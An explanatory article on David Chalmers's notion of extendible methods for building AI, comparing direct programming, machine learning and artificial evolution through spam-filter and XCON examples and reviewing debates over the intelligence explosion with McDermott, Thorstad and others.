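# Extendible methods for building AI: whether direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution can be scaled up

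## What is an extendible method, and what are the three ways of building AI?

An extendible method is a way of building artificial intelligence that its builders can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The term comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 and again in a 2010 paper. He argued that if somebody built a machine as intelligent as a human, machines more intelligent than any human would follow within decades, because the method that produced the first machine would probably still have room for improvement. He named three methods that he thought were likely to be extendible: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution.

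### The extension argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be human-level AI within centuries, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. Each step assumes that there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop building them.

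He supports the first step by pointing out that we may one day simulate a human brain, and that biological evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. For the last step he relies on the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than us at designing machines would design a better one still. Extendible methods come in only at the middle step, from human-level AI to AI+, which runs as follows:

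1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, we will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produces human-level AI will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". This definition makes the second premise close to trivial, because if people can easily improve a method, they will soon have the capacity to improve it. The third premise also becomes close to trivial, because improving a method that already produces human-level AI will produce something more intelligent, though strictly the improvement must be large enough to cover the distance from an average human to the most intelligent one. An opponent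 who accepts the definition can therefore deny little except the first premise.

That premise is stronger than it looks. It means that whatever method first reaches the human level will still be easy to improve when it gets there. Whether this is true depends on how particular methods behave when people develop them further, so no definition can settle it. Chalmers allows that human-level AI may come directly from an extendible method, or from a nonextendible one that soon leads us to an extendible one. He is confident mainly because he thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, it should be possible through learning or evolution. He finds it implausible that humans might already be at or near a peak of possible intelligence. His later answer to his critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, adds that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this step.

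Biological reproduction is the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method, because nobody knows how to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Chalmers points out that having better sex does not have this effect. Genetic engineering might one day make children more intelligent, but the method being extended would then be genetic engineering.

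His other contrast case is brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Making an emulation more faithful may bring it closer to the intelligence of the original, but even a perfect emulation of an average person is only as intelligent as that person. Running it a thousand times faster does not help, because Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. He grants that emulation could still help us reach AI+ sooner. Fast emulated researchers, working in large groups, might find an extendible method before we would, and experimenters might alter an emulated brain or learn from it how thinking works. But in each case the extra intelligence comes from something other than emulation.

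### One task, three methods

People write code in all three of the methods that Chalmers considers extendible, but the methods differ in how much of the finished system's ability people put there themselves. This difference is easier to see in a small task than in human-level AI. Telling junk mail from ordinary mail is a convenient example because programmers have tried all three methods on it.

In direct programming, people write the system's rules, knowledge and procedures themselves. To build a spam filter this way, a programmer reads a lot of spam, notices its peculiarities, and writes a rule for each. Paul Graham spent about six months doing this. The first results were encouraging. Graham (2002) reports in *A Plan for Spam* that checking for the single word "click" would catch 79.7 per cent of the spam in his collection, with 1.2 per cent false positives (legitimate messages marked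 as spam). But the last few per cent of spam got very hard to recognise, and each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more legitimate mail.

Graham then turned to machine learning, in which people write a learning procedure and the system's abilities come from data or experience. He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 ordinary ones, and his program counted how often each word occurred in each pile. Let b be a word's occurrences in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and let g be twice its occurrences in ordinary mail divided by the number of ordinary messages. (The doubling guards against false positives.) The word's spam probability is then

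p = b / (b + g).

A word that turns up 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the ordinary mail gets b = 0.01 and g = 0.005, so p is about 0.67. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].

Two words at 0.97 and 0.99, for example, would combine to 0.9997 if there were no other evidence. Any email that scores above 0.9 goes into the spam folder. This filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. It also used clues that Graham had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham wrote both filters and measured the results on his own mail, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it does show that he only had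 to write a procedure for counting, because the information about what indicates spam came from the mail.

Most machine learning today uses neural networks, and spam filtering offers a very small example. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter built on hand-written rules, each with a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that a message triggers and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains. Release 3.2.0 had 70 rules with fixed scores and 590 with adjustable ones, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *The SpamAssassin Challenge*, and 590 scores are too many to tune sensibly by hand.

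Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, describes a program that sets them with a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its parameters. Here they are a weight wᵢ for each rule, which the program later converts into that rule's score, and one additional number, the bias. Let xᵢ be 1 if the message triggers rule i and 0 if it does not. The network computes

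f = bias + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and then y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ),

where y always lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means "spam". The right answer t is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. To train the network one needs a measure of how wrong it is, and this measure is the loss. Stern's program uses the average of (t − y)² over the training messages by default, so that lower is better.

Training nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. For each message, the program calculates E = y(1 − y)(t − y) and changes the weight of every triggered rule by E times a step size, divided by one more than the number of triggered rules. Suppose a spam message triggers three rules and the network returns y = 0.5, halfway between ordinary and spam. Then E = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and with the default step size of 2, each of the three weights goes up by 0.0625. If the message were ordinary, each would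 go down by the same amount. By default, the program goes through the whole collection fifteen times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Stern's perceptron needed very little, about 15 seconds on a home computer of the time.

Larger neural networks connect many such units, so that the outputs of some serve as inputs to others. A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Spam filtering is a related task. Graham noted that a filter based on pairs of words would in effect be a text generator running in reverse. Developers usually then train an LLM further, often by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful behaviour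 instead of providing examples to imitate. A chess program learns this way when it plays against itself and receives only the result of each game, without being shown the right moves.

The third method, artificial evolution, starts with a population of programs or networks and varies and selects them over many generations. SpamAssassin's developers used a genetic algorithm, which works this way, for the same job before they had Stern's perceptron. Each member of the population is a complete list of scores, which defines a slightly different filter. The algorithm tests every filter on mail that people have already sorted and gives it a fitness value, which determines whether it survives. It discards the poor filters, makes altered copies and mixtures of the good ones, and repeats the process.

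Fitness and loss can measure much the same thing. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* describes both the genetic algorithm and the perceptron as attempts to minimise wrongly flagged mail and missed spam. But the perceptron's formula gives a direction of change for every triggered rule after every message. A genetic algorithm has only each filter's overall result to go by, so it must try variants to find improvements, which takes longer. Stern, the perceptron's own author, said the genetic algorithm took several hours on high-end machines and the perceptron took 15 seconds. Even so, Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* says the perceptron "acted up" when the developers prepared release 3.2.0, and they went back to the genetic algorithm.

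In SpamAssassin only the scores evolve, and people still write the rules. Other projects have evolved more of the filter. Katirai's student project, *Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1999), applied genetic programming, in which whole programs vary and compete, and compared the results with those of naive Bayes, a statistical method similar to Graham's. *An evolutionary learning spam filter system* presents a filter whose set of rules evolves on training mail. In *Spam Filter Analysis*, Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen simulated mail traffic under different conditions and found that filters based on genetic algorithms were strongest on a mail server, while Bayesian filters were the better choice for individual users.

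### What it means to extend each method

Chalmers says that a directly programmed AI could be improved in multiple ways, like almost every program written so far. With machine learning or artificial evolution, he says, we could improve the algorithm and extend the learning or evolutionary process.

To extend the hand-written spam filter, somebody has to notice another feature of spam, write a rule for it, and check that the new rule does no harm alongside the old ones. Graham's six months suggest that this work gets harder as it goes on. His learned filter can improve through a better algorithm or through more learning with the same one. As a change to the algorithm, he proposed counting pairs of words as well as single ones, because "offers" on its own had a spam probability of 0.96, while he expected "special offers" to come out at 0.99 and "approach offers" at 0.1 or less. More learning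 helps when spammers misspell a word to get past the rules, because the filter counts the new spelling in the next batch of mail and soon treats it as stronger evidence of spam than the old one. An evolved filter can likewise improve through better ways of varying and selecting candidates, or through a bigger population and more generations.

So new ideas can improve all three methods, but machine learning and artificial evolution can also be improved without new insight, by adding data and computation. Whether that will improve them enough is an empirical question, and spam filtering offers little evidence about it. A filter that catches all the spam and loses no ordinary mail can't get any better, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for intelligence in general.

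### Which route Chalmers favoured

A method can be easy to extend and still be an unpromising way to reach the human level. Chalmers thought this of direct programming. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), an audience member's account dated the day after Chalmers's 2009 talk, reports that he called direct programming "really hard", brain emulation "not extendible" and learning "still hard", and said simulated evolution was "where my money is".

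Other listeners had the same impression. According to a report of the talk in The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way and said that direct human methods would not do it. He wanted to place computer programs in a simulated environment and select the cleverest, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), and he cited human intelligence as proof that such a process can work. He also thought this route was safer than the others because people could seal off the simulated world from their own. Some weeks later he repeated his preference in a talk at the City University of New York. A post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had neither defined his levels of intelligence nor argued for the steps between them.

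In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gives definitions and arguments, and is more cautious about the routes to AI. He still doubts that direct programming will be the route that succeeds, but he doesn't rule out any other route or favour learning over evolution, or the reverse. He adds that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult and that the long run of failed predictions should temper optimism, although he puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

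The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. They came from machine learning, the route that Chalmers had called "still hard".

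## How much further must a method go for the argument to work?

Whichever method first produces human-level AI, the step to AI+ requires only that people can extend that method a little. A method that took machines from the level of an average human to just above the most intelligent human would be enough, even if nobody could improve it further. The step does not depend on the much stronger claim that people can go on extending a method without limit. The two claims are easy to confuse, as a 2012 exchange between Chalmers and Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, shows.

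### Gains that shrink

McDermott objected that a series of improvements may have a limit. If each increase in intelligence is smaller than the last by a constant factor, the increases add up to a finite amount, however many there are. Chalmers had already given an example of such diminishing returns in 2010, in which one improvement makes a system 10 per cent more intelligent, the next adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is

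1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so infinitely many improvements add about 21 per cent, and the first three already account for 18. Steady gains of 10 per cent behave quite differently. After n improvements they multiply to 1.1ⁿ, which is about 97 at the forty-eighth and about 107 at the forty-ninth. A hundredfold increase is the figure that Chalmers suggests, purely for illustration, as enough for AI++.

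Each improvement can also bring a smaller gain than the last without the total having a limit. Suppose the first improvement raises intelligence by 10 per cent, the second by 10/2 per cent, the third by 10/3 per cent, and so on. Intelligence then doubles only after about 620 improvements and grows a hundredfold only after some 6 × 10¹⁹. People could extend such a method for ever and, in practice, never come close to AI++.

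According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth in steps becomes infinite within a finite time if and only if the gains add up without bound and the waiting times between them add up to a finite total. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the first requirement, and waits that shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, meet the second, although the whole process would then last about a hundred times as long as its first round. If the waits don't shrink fast enough, even extremely rapid gains don't produce a singularity in this sense. Getting to AI+ requires only a sufficient gain within a few decades.

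Chalmers replied to McDermott that his own definitions already exclude shrinking gains. He calls the first system beyond the human level AI₁, and he writes δ for the amount by which it surpasses its creator. A later system counts as the next in the series only if it surpasses its own creator by at least δ. This is correct, but it moves the difficulty to the premise that every system in the series will produce a successor. If the creator is at 100 and AI₁ at 110, δ is 10. If the percentage gain then halves to 5%, the best system AI₁ can build is at 115.5, only 5.5 above AI₁. In that case there is no AI₂, and the premise is false. Chalmers grants that one can question this premise, but says McDermott's point about limits gives no reason to.

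His answer is better for the step from human-level AI to AI+, where he says "small finite extendibility is enough". How much is enough depends on the gap between an average human and the most intelligent one. If that gap were 15 per cent, the halving gains would cover it in two improvements. If it were 30 per cent, they would never cover it, and McDermott's limit would block even AI+. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because IQ scores only place people relative to each other and there is no accepted scale on which one person has 15 per cent more intelligence than another.

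Chalmers hints at how large a step he has in mind. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ levels by themselves. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and that the resulting gain of 90 points in 300 years would amount at best to AI+. He also conceded in 2010 that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there will be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom, and by how much.

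### Extendible methods and P = NP

McDermott's other objection comes from the theory of computation. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Suppose a salesman wants to know whether any round trip through 20 cities is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. He can check a proposed route by adding up 20 distances. To find one by trying every route, he might have to go through about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them, and a twenty-first city would multiply that number by 20. Faster procedures than this exist,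 but nobody knows one that always gives the right answer in polynomial time. The salesman's problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time procedure for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

In McDermott's formal version, each round of improvement yields a new program that must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in some NP-complete class. That size grows as a polynomial in the number of rounds. For example, the first program might have to solve every tour problem of up to 20 cities, the next every one of up to 40, and so on. If the rounds are also quick, anyone with a 2,000-city problem could run the method for a hundred rounds and give the problem to the resulting program. That would be a polynomial-time procedure for an NP-complete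 problem, so if P and NP differ, no method is extendible in McDermott's sense.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in a book chapter, agreed that P and NP probably differ but denied that this matters. An intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. It doesn't require solving every NP-complete problem efficiently, which humans can't do either. For example, a haulage firm can use routes that are close to the shortest, and a machine could beat the firm's planners by finding slightly shorter ones. Muehlhauser reported sending this rebuttal to McDermott, who said he agreed with it. (He and Salamon also noted that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article after a miscommunication, and they recommended the corrected version.) The rebuttal does not address the separate complexity-theory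 argument against machine learning.

### Is there room just above the human level?

The rebuttal leaves open whether existing methods are extendible enough. The record of ordinary programs, which Chalmers cites, is weak evidence that a method will still have room for improvement once it reaches the human level, because all those programs fell short of that level.

McDermott seems not to have doubted this much. By Chalmers's account, he allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems and thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible, but he disputed AI++. Chalmers replied that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. He argued that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far above us as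 we are above dogs. Such a being would work more than 150 million times faster, without counting the number of geniuses it matched. But Chalmers stipulates that greater speed is not greater intelligence, so his reply concerns what such a being could do, not whether it would strictly count as AI++.

Anybody who wants to stop the argument before AI+ must put the ceiling lower than McDermott did, perhaps by holding that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers says that physics and computation may well impose limits, but that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach them. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds that our ancestors' brains grew larger over evolutionary time, which suggests that the marginal return on a larger brain was rising, presumably because the wiring was getting better. That return is reproductive success,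 though, so the evidence bears only indirectly on how much intelligence is possible.

A subtler suggestion is that human-level systems sit at a local maximum, where no small change would improve them even though better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because intelligence has an enormous number of dimensions, and therefore many ways to improve.

The number of dimensions along which a design can be altered supports Chalmers's argument only if improvements are not too rare. If each independent alteration had an even chance of improving the design, the chance that none of ten would help is 1 in 1,024, and for a hundred it is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But the parts of a working design depend on each other, and most random changes to a working program break it. If each alteration had only one chance in a million of helping, all hundred would almost certainly fail.

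Chalmers's other answer is that designers can leap as well as climb. In what he calls "hill-leaping", they see a promising region some distance away and go straight there. Paul Graham did this with his spam filter when he gave up on hand-written rules and started counting words. Adjusting a single rule would not have turned the first filter into the second. Chalmers accepts that climbing and leaping together might leave some regions out of reach, but he thinks they can take us far beyond ordinary human capacities.

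Hill-leaping creates a problem for the extension argument, however, because Chalmers classes ordinary extendibility as a kind of hill-climbing. If human-level AI turned out to sit on a foothill, a leap might still lead to AI+, but only through a different method, and the claim that the original method was easy to improve would be false. Somebody would also have to find that different method. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to come up with new and better methods all the time, which is reasonable for the steps after AI+. For the step to AI+ itself, only humans and machines of about human level would be available to do this.

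Another possible limit is the builders' own intelligence. Perhaps more intelligent designs exist, but people cannot produce anything above their own level. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a quite different route from human intelligence, so their users need not understand themselves first. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a more powerful computational class, and so can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replies that intelligence is not the same as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the class of ordinary computers, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was anywhere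 near the highest intelligence possible within it.

Only for methods whose results do not depend on a human model would it be a strange coincidence if the ceiling fell in the narrow band between an average human and the most intelligent one. Brain emulation could have a ceiling there without any coincidence, because the quality of the original brain sets the limit. A learning procedure that only imitated people might have a similar ceiling for a similar reason.

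### The proportionality thesis

For the steps beyond AI+, Chalmers relies on a different assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers makes this precise as follows. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest intelligence that x could give to a system of its own making. For the explosion to begin, G′ must be greater than G in our own case, so that we can build something better than ourselves. For it to continue, whenever one system a in the resulting line is more intelligent than another system b,

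G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If our intelligence is 100 and we can build a system at 110, that system is 10 per cent more intelligent than we are. By the inequality, it can then build something at least 10 per cent better than we can, which means at least 121. The next system can build one at 133.1 or more, and so on. The inequality isn't needed to get from 100 to 110, because being able to build something better than ourselves is enough for AI+. Proportionality matters only for the steps after that.

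Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within some class of systems that we can build, and only for a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. At 10 per cent a generation, capacity would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations, well within that limit. His evidence for the thesis is thin, though. He says that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to many kinds of breakthrough, and so to a next increase of much more than 10 per cent. He adds that the fairly small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In his reply to critics, he says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

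Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". He finds two weak points in this argument. We can train ordinary teachers, but it is far from clear that any simple extension of our training would produce a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another need not have pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, especially once the capacity of the human brain begins to limit what anybody can learn.

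So the parody casts doubt on the step to AI+ as well as on proportionality. Chalmers notes that a defender of the intelligence explosion can say that AI design differs from teaching in both respects. The most obvious difference is that a teacher must work with the pupil's existing brain, whereas an AI designer can change the system itself. But this helps only as far as the designer is free to change what matters. A designer limited to the same chips and data is in something like the teacher's position.

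### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad has since given the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers wanted for it. In the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible growth assumptions. In the journal version, Thorstad (2024) calls them "undersupported", a milder charge, because a claim can be plausible even when its defenders have not given good reasons for it.

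Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth that looks fast can fall well short of that. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes 20. Fast growth may also stop. World population rose so steeply in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

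Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example does not depend on such forecasts. We cannot tell from a single case in the earliest days of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made, whether proportionality would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the capacity for design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. It also isn't obvious that his machines had any capacity for design, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These points are hard to answer, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

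Thorstad makes a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in 2014 that intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to I and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that the difficulty falls as 1/I, so that the rate is proportional to I² and I becomes infinite in finite time. His evidence was that capacity had doubled steadily under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad replies that for computer chips the effort had risen enormously.

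Thorstad has more general reasons for doubt, but some apply less than others to the step to AI+. He demands extraordinary evidence for the claim of sustained, explosive growth, but a single modest improvement on a human-level system is hardly an extraordinary thing to expect. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find over time, and he cites falling research productivity in several fields. But he concedes that this may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

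*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula that shows how much this concession matters. In its model, A is the level of technology, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the increase in A^β is proportional to the total research done, after a correction for duplicated work. If β is 2, for example, and A starts at 1, a 10 per cent increase takes 1.1² − 1 = 0.21 units of research, while a hundredfold increase takes 100² − 1 = 9,999 units, or nearly 48,000 times as much. Returns that diminish this steeply would ruin the prospects of reaching AI++ but would hardly matter if a 10 per cent increase were enough.

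Much the same is true of bottlenecks and physical limits. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. This limits the later stages of an explosion, but a tenfold speed-up would be plenty for a first improvement. Finite energy and the laws of physics will eventually stop any growth, but they would prevent AI+ only if the limits they set happened to fall at the human level.

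The objection that does apply to the step to AI+ concerns how much computing power it would take. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, each further increment requires several times as much computing power as the one before, and even a small step past the human level might require a great deal. The step would still be finite, however, and how small a linear gain is depends on the scale. In chess, every additional 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially in terms of odds. Thorstad's appeal to such measures therefore faces the same problem about scales that Chalmers had acknowledged in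 his own argument.

### Replies to Thorstad

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics in a draft paper, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They support the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI systems enough to matter for safety. Neither paper shows that proportionality holds over an unlimited number of generations, but the argument for AI+ doesn't require that.

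Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that when AI systems do the research, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. A reader of the draft objected that identical copies would not bring new ideas as new colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept increasingly weak candidates. The reader agreed that a couple of copies would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about large numbers of copies.

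Several recent models give conditions under which AI research would accelerate under its own power, which are close to the conditions for something like proportionality to hold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research accelerates in this way if r*, a measure of returns to research, is greater than 1. If r* equals 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls, but technology keeps improving. Technology could therefore improve a good deal further, even past the human level, without self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions against inferring an explosion from current trends, because rapid growth can occur without small gains amplifying themselves, and even when they do, capability may not grow indefinitely.

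The evidence on where AI research stands is mixed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for accelerating growth. By a rough estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration at one company, Anthropic, would sustain itself if moving from the model Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even a fourfold uplift from AI, very probably an overestimate according to the paper, would come to only 9 per cent for each point on the capability index it uses. The figure is probably rising, according to the same paper, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

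## Does programming intelligence by hand scale?

Chalmers cites the long record of improvable programs as an advantage of direct programming. Another advantage is that people can read the programs they write. When a hand-written system makes a mistake, its programmers can look for the rule responsible, correct it, and explain what they changed, which nobody can do with a single parameter in a large neural network.

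An extendible method must be *easy* to improve, and a program may keep improving while each improvement takes more work than the last. Most doubts about direct programming concern the amount of work, rather than whether improvement is possible. In 1986, the computer scientist John McCarthy complained in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting all of it, starting with the data structures.

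### The upkeep of XCON

XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to configure computers. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines DEC sold were one of a kind, and someone had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts. After several failed attempts to automate the job with conventional software, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of Chalmers). He called his program R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

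John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program worked. Each rule had conditions and actions. The program kept a description of the order and the partly configured machine in a working memory. On every cycle it picked a rule whose conditions matched this memory and carried out the rule's actions, which changed the memory and made other rules applicable. For example, one rule applied when the next module to place was a multiplexer terminal interface, there were enough free slots of the right type, and the module had no panel space yet. Its action was to switch to the task of checking the panel space. If two rules applied and one matched everything the other did and more, the program chose the more specific one. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each step on average, but the rules contained enough knowledge to pick the right path with little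 searching.

The first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It could configure simple orders, and John McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. DEC then tested it on 50 orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Regular use began in January 1980. When users asked for two abilities nobody had planned for, the programmers added them with almost no change to the existing rules. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate that the system eventually saved $40 million a year. So far, it had grown as one would hope with an extendible method.

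The difficulty was getting the knowledge out of people. The experts could not list everything they knew in advance, and often noticed that a rule was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. They swore that they had explained everything about two parts of the task, so John McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules, but the experts had left things out. A hand-written system can grow only as fast as people can find the relevant knowledge and put it into rules, which AI researchers call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Over eight months in 1980, DEC's staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of those problems came from wrong or missing configuration knowledge, or about one order in six.

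Adding rules piecemeal also made the program harder to understand. In 1980 the Carnegie Mellon team rewrote it in a newer version of its programming language and cut it from 750 rules to about 500, although the new version could do more. By the end of that year it had grown to 850 rules, and John McDermott expected it to need at least one more rewrite. Polit, a DEC employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's own group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. XCON had about 1,000 rules by then, and 2,500 by the time Polit described it. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

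By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about twelve rules every working day. The paper describes XCON's performance as satisfactory but reports that the system was becoming more and more difficult to change.

Upkeep can grow faster than the number of rules because a new rule may interfere with an old one. For instance, a more specific rule takes precedence over a general one whenever both apply, even if its author didn't have the general rule in mind. With n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might interfere. That is 31,125 pairs for the original 250 rules and 19,216,900 for 6,200 rules, so the number of pairs grew more than 600-fold while the number of rules grew 25-fold. If half the rules change in a year, about three-quarters of all pairs contain at least one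 changed rule.

Nineteen million is an upper bound, and the real number of conflicts must have been far smaller. Most pairs never interact, because each rule belongs to a particular part of the task, and a rule about arranging cabinets on the floor has nothing to do with one about terminal interfaces. If the 6,200 rules fell into 62 groups of 100 and interfered only within their own group, there would be 306,900 pairs that could conflict. As long as the groups stayed that size, the number of such pairs would grow only in proportion to the number of rules. This is why DEC began to divide the rules into modules and developed a new language, RIME, in which to write XCON's successor.

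The yearly turnover is weaker evidence against direct programming than it looks, because much of it came from changes in DEC's products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later system at AT&T and reports that some of the company's products changed almost as fast. Its developers found it easier to maintain, partly because its language detected many inconsistencies automatically. Better tools can therefore make upkeep easier, but a team must still learn about each change from somebody and write it down. The AT&T developers' main complaint was that the engineers had no control over when the changes came.

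### AM and Eurisko

XCON's programmers had to supply all of its knowledge. Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, tried to avoid this by writing rules for discovering new knowledge. His program AM, described in his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic suggested trying a more general version of a concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored by how promising they were, and always carried out the one with the highest score, which could add new concepts and tasks. In this way it arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

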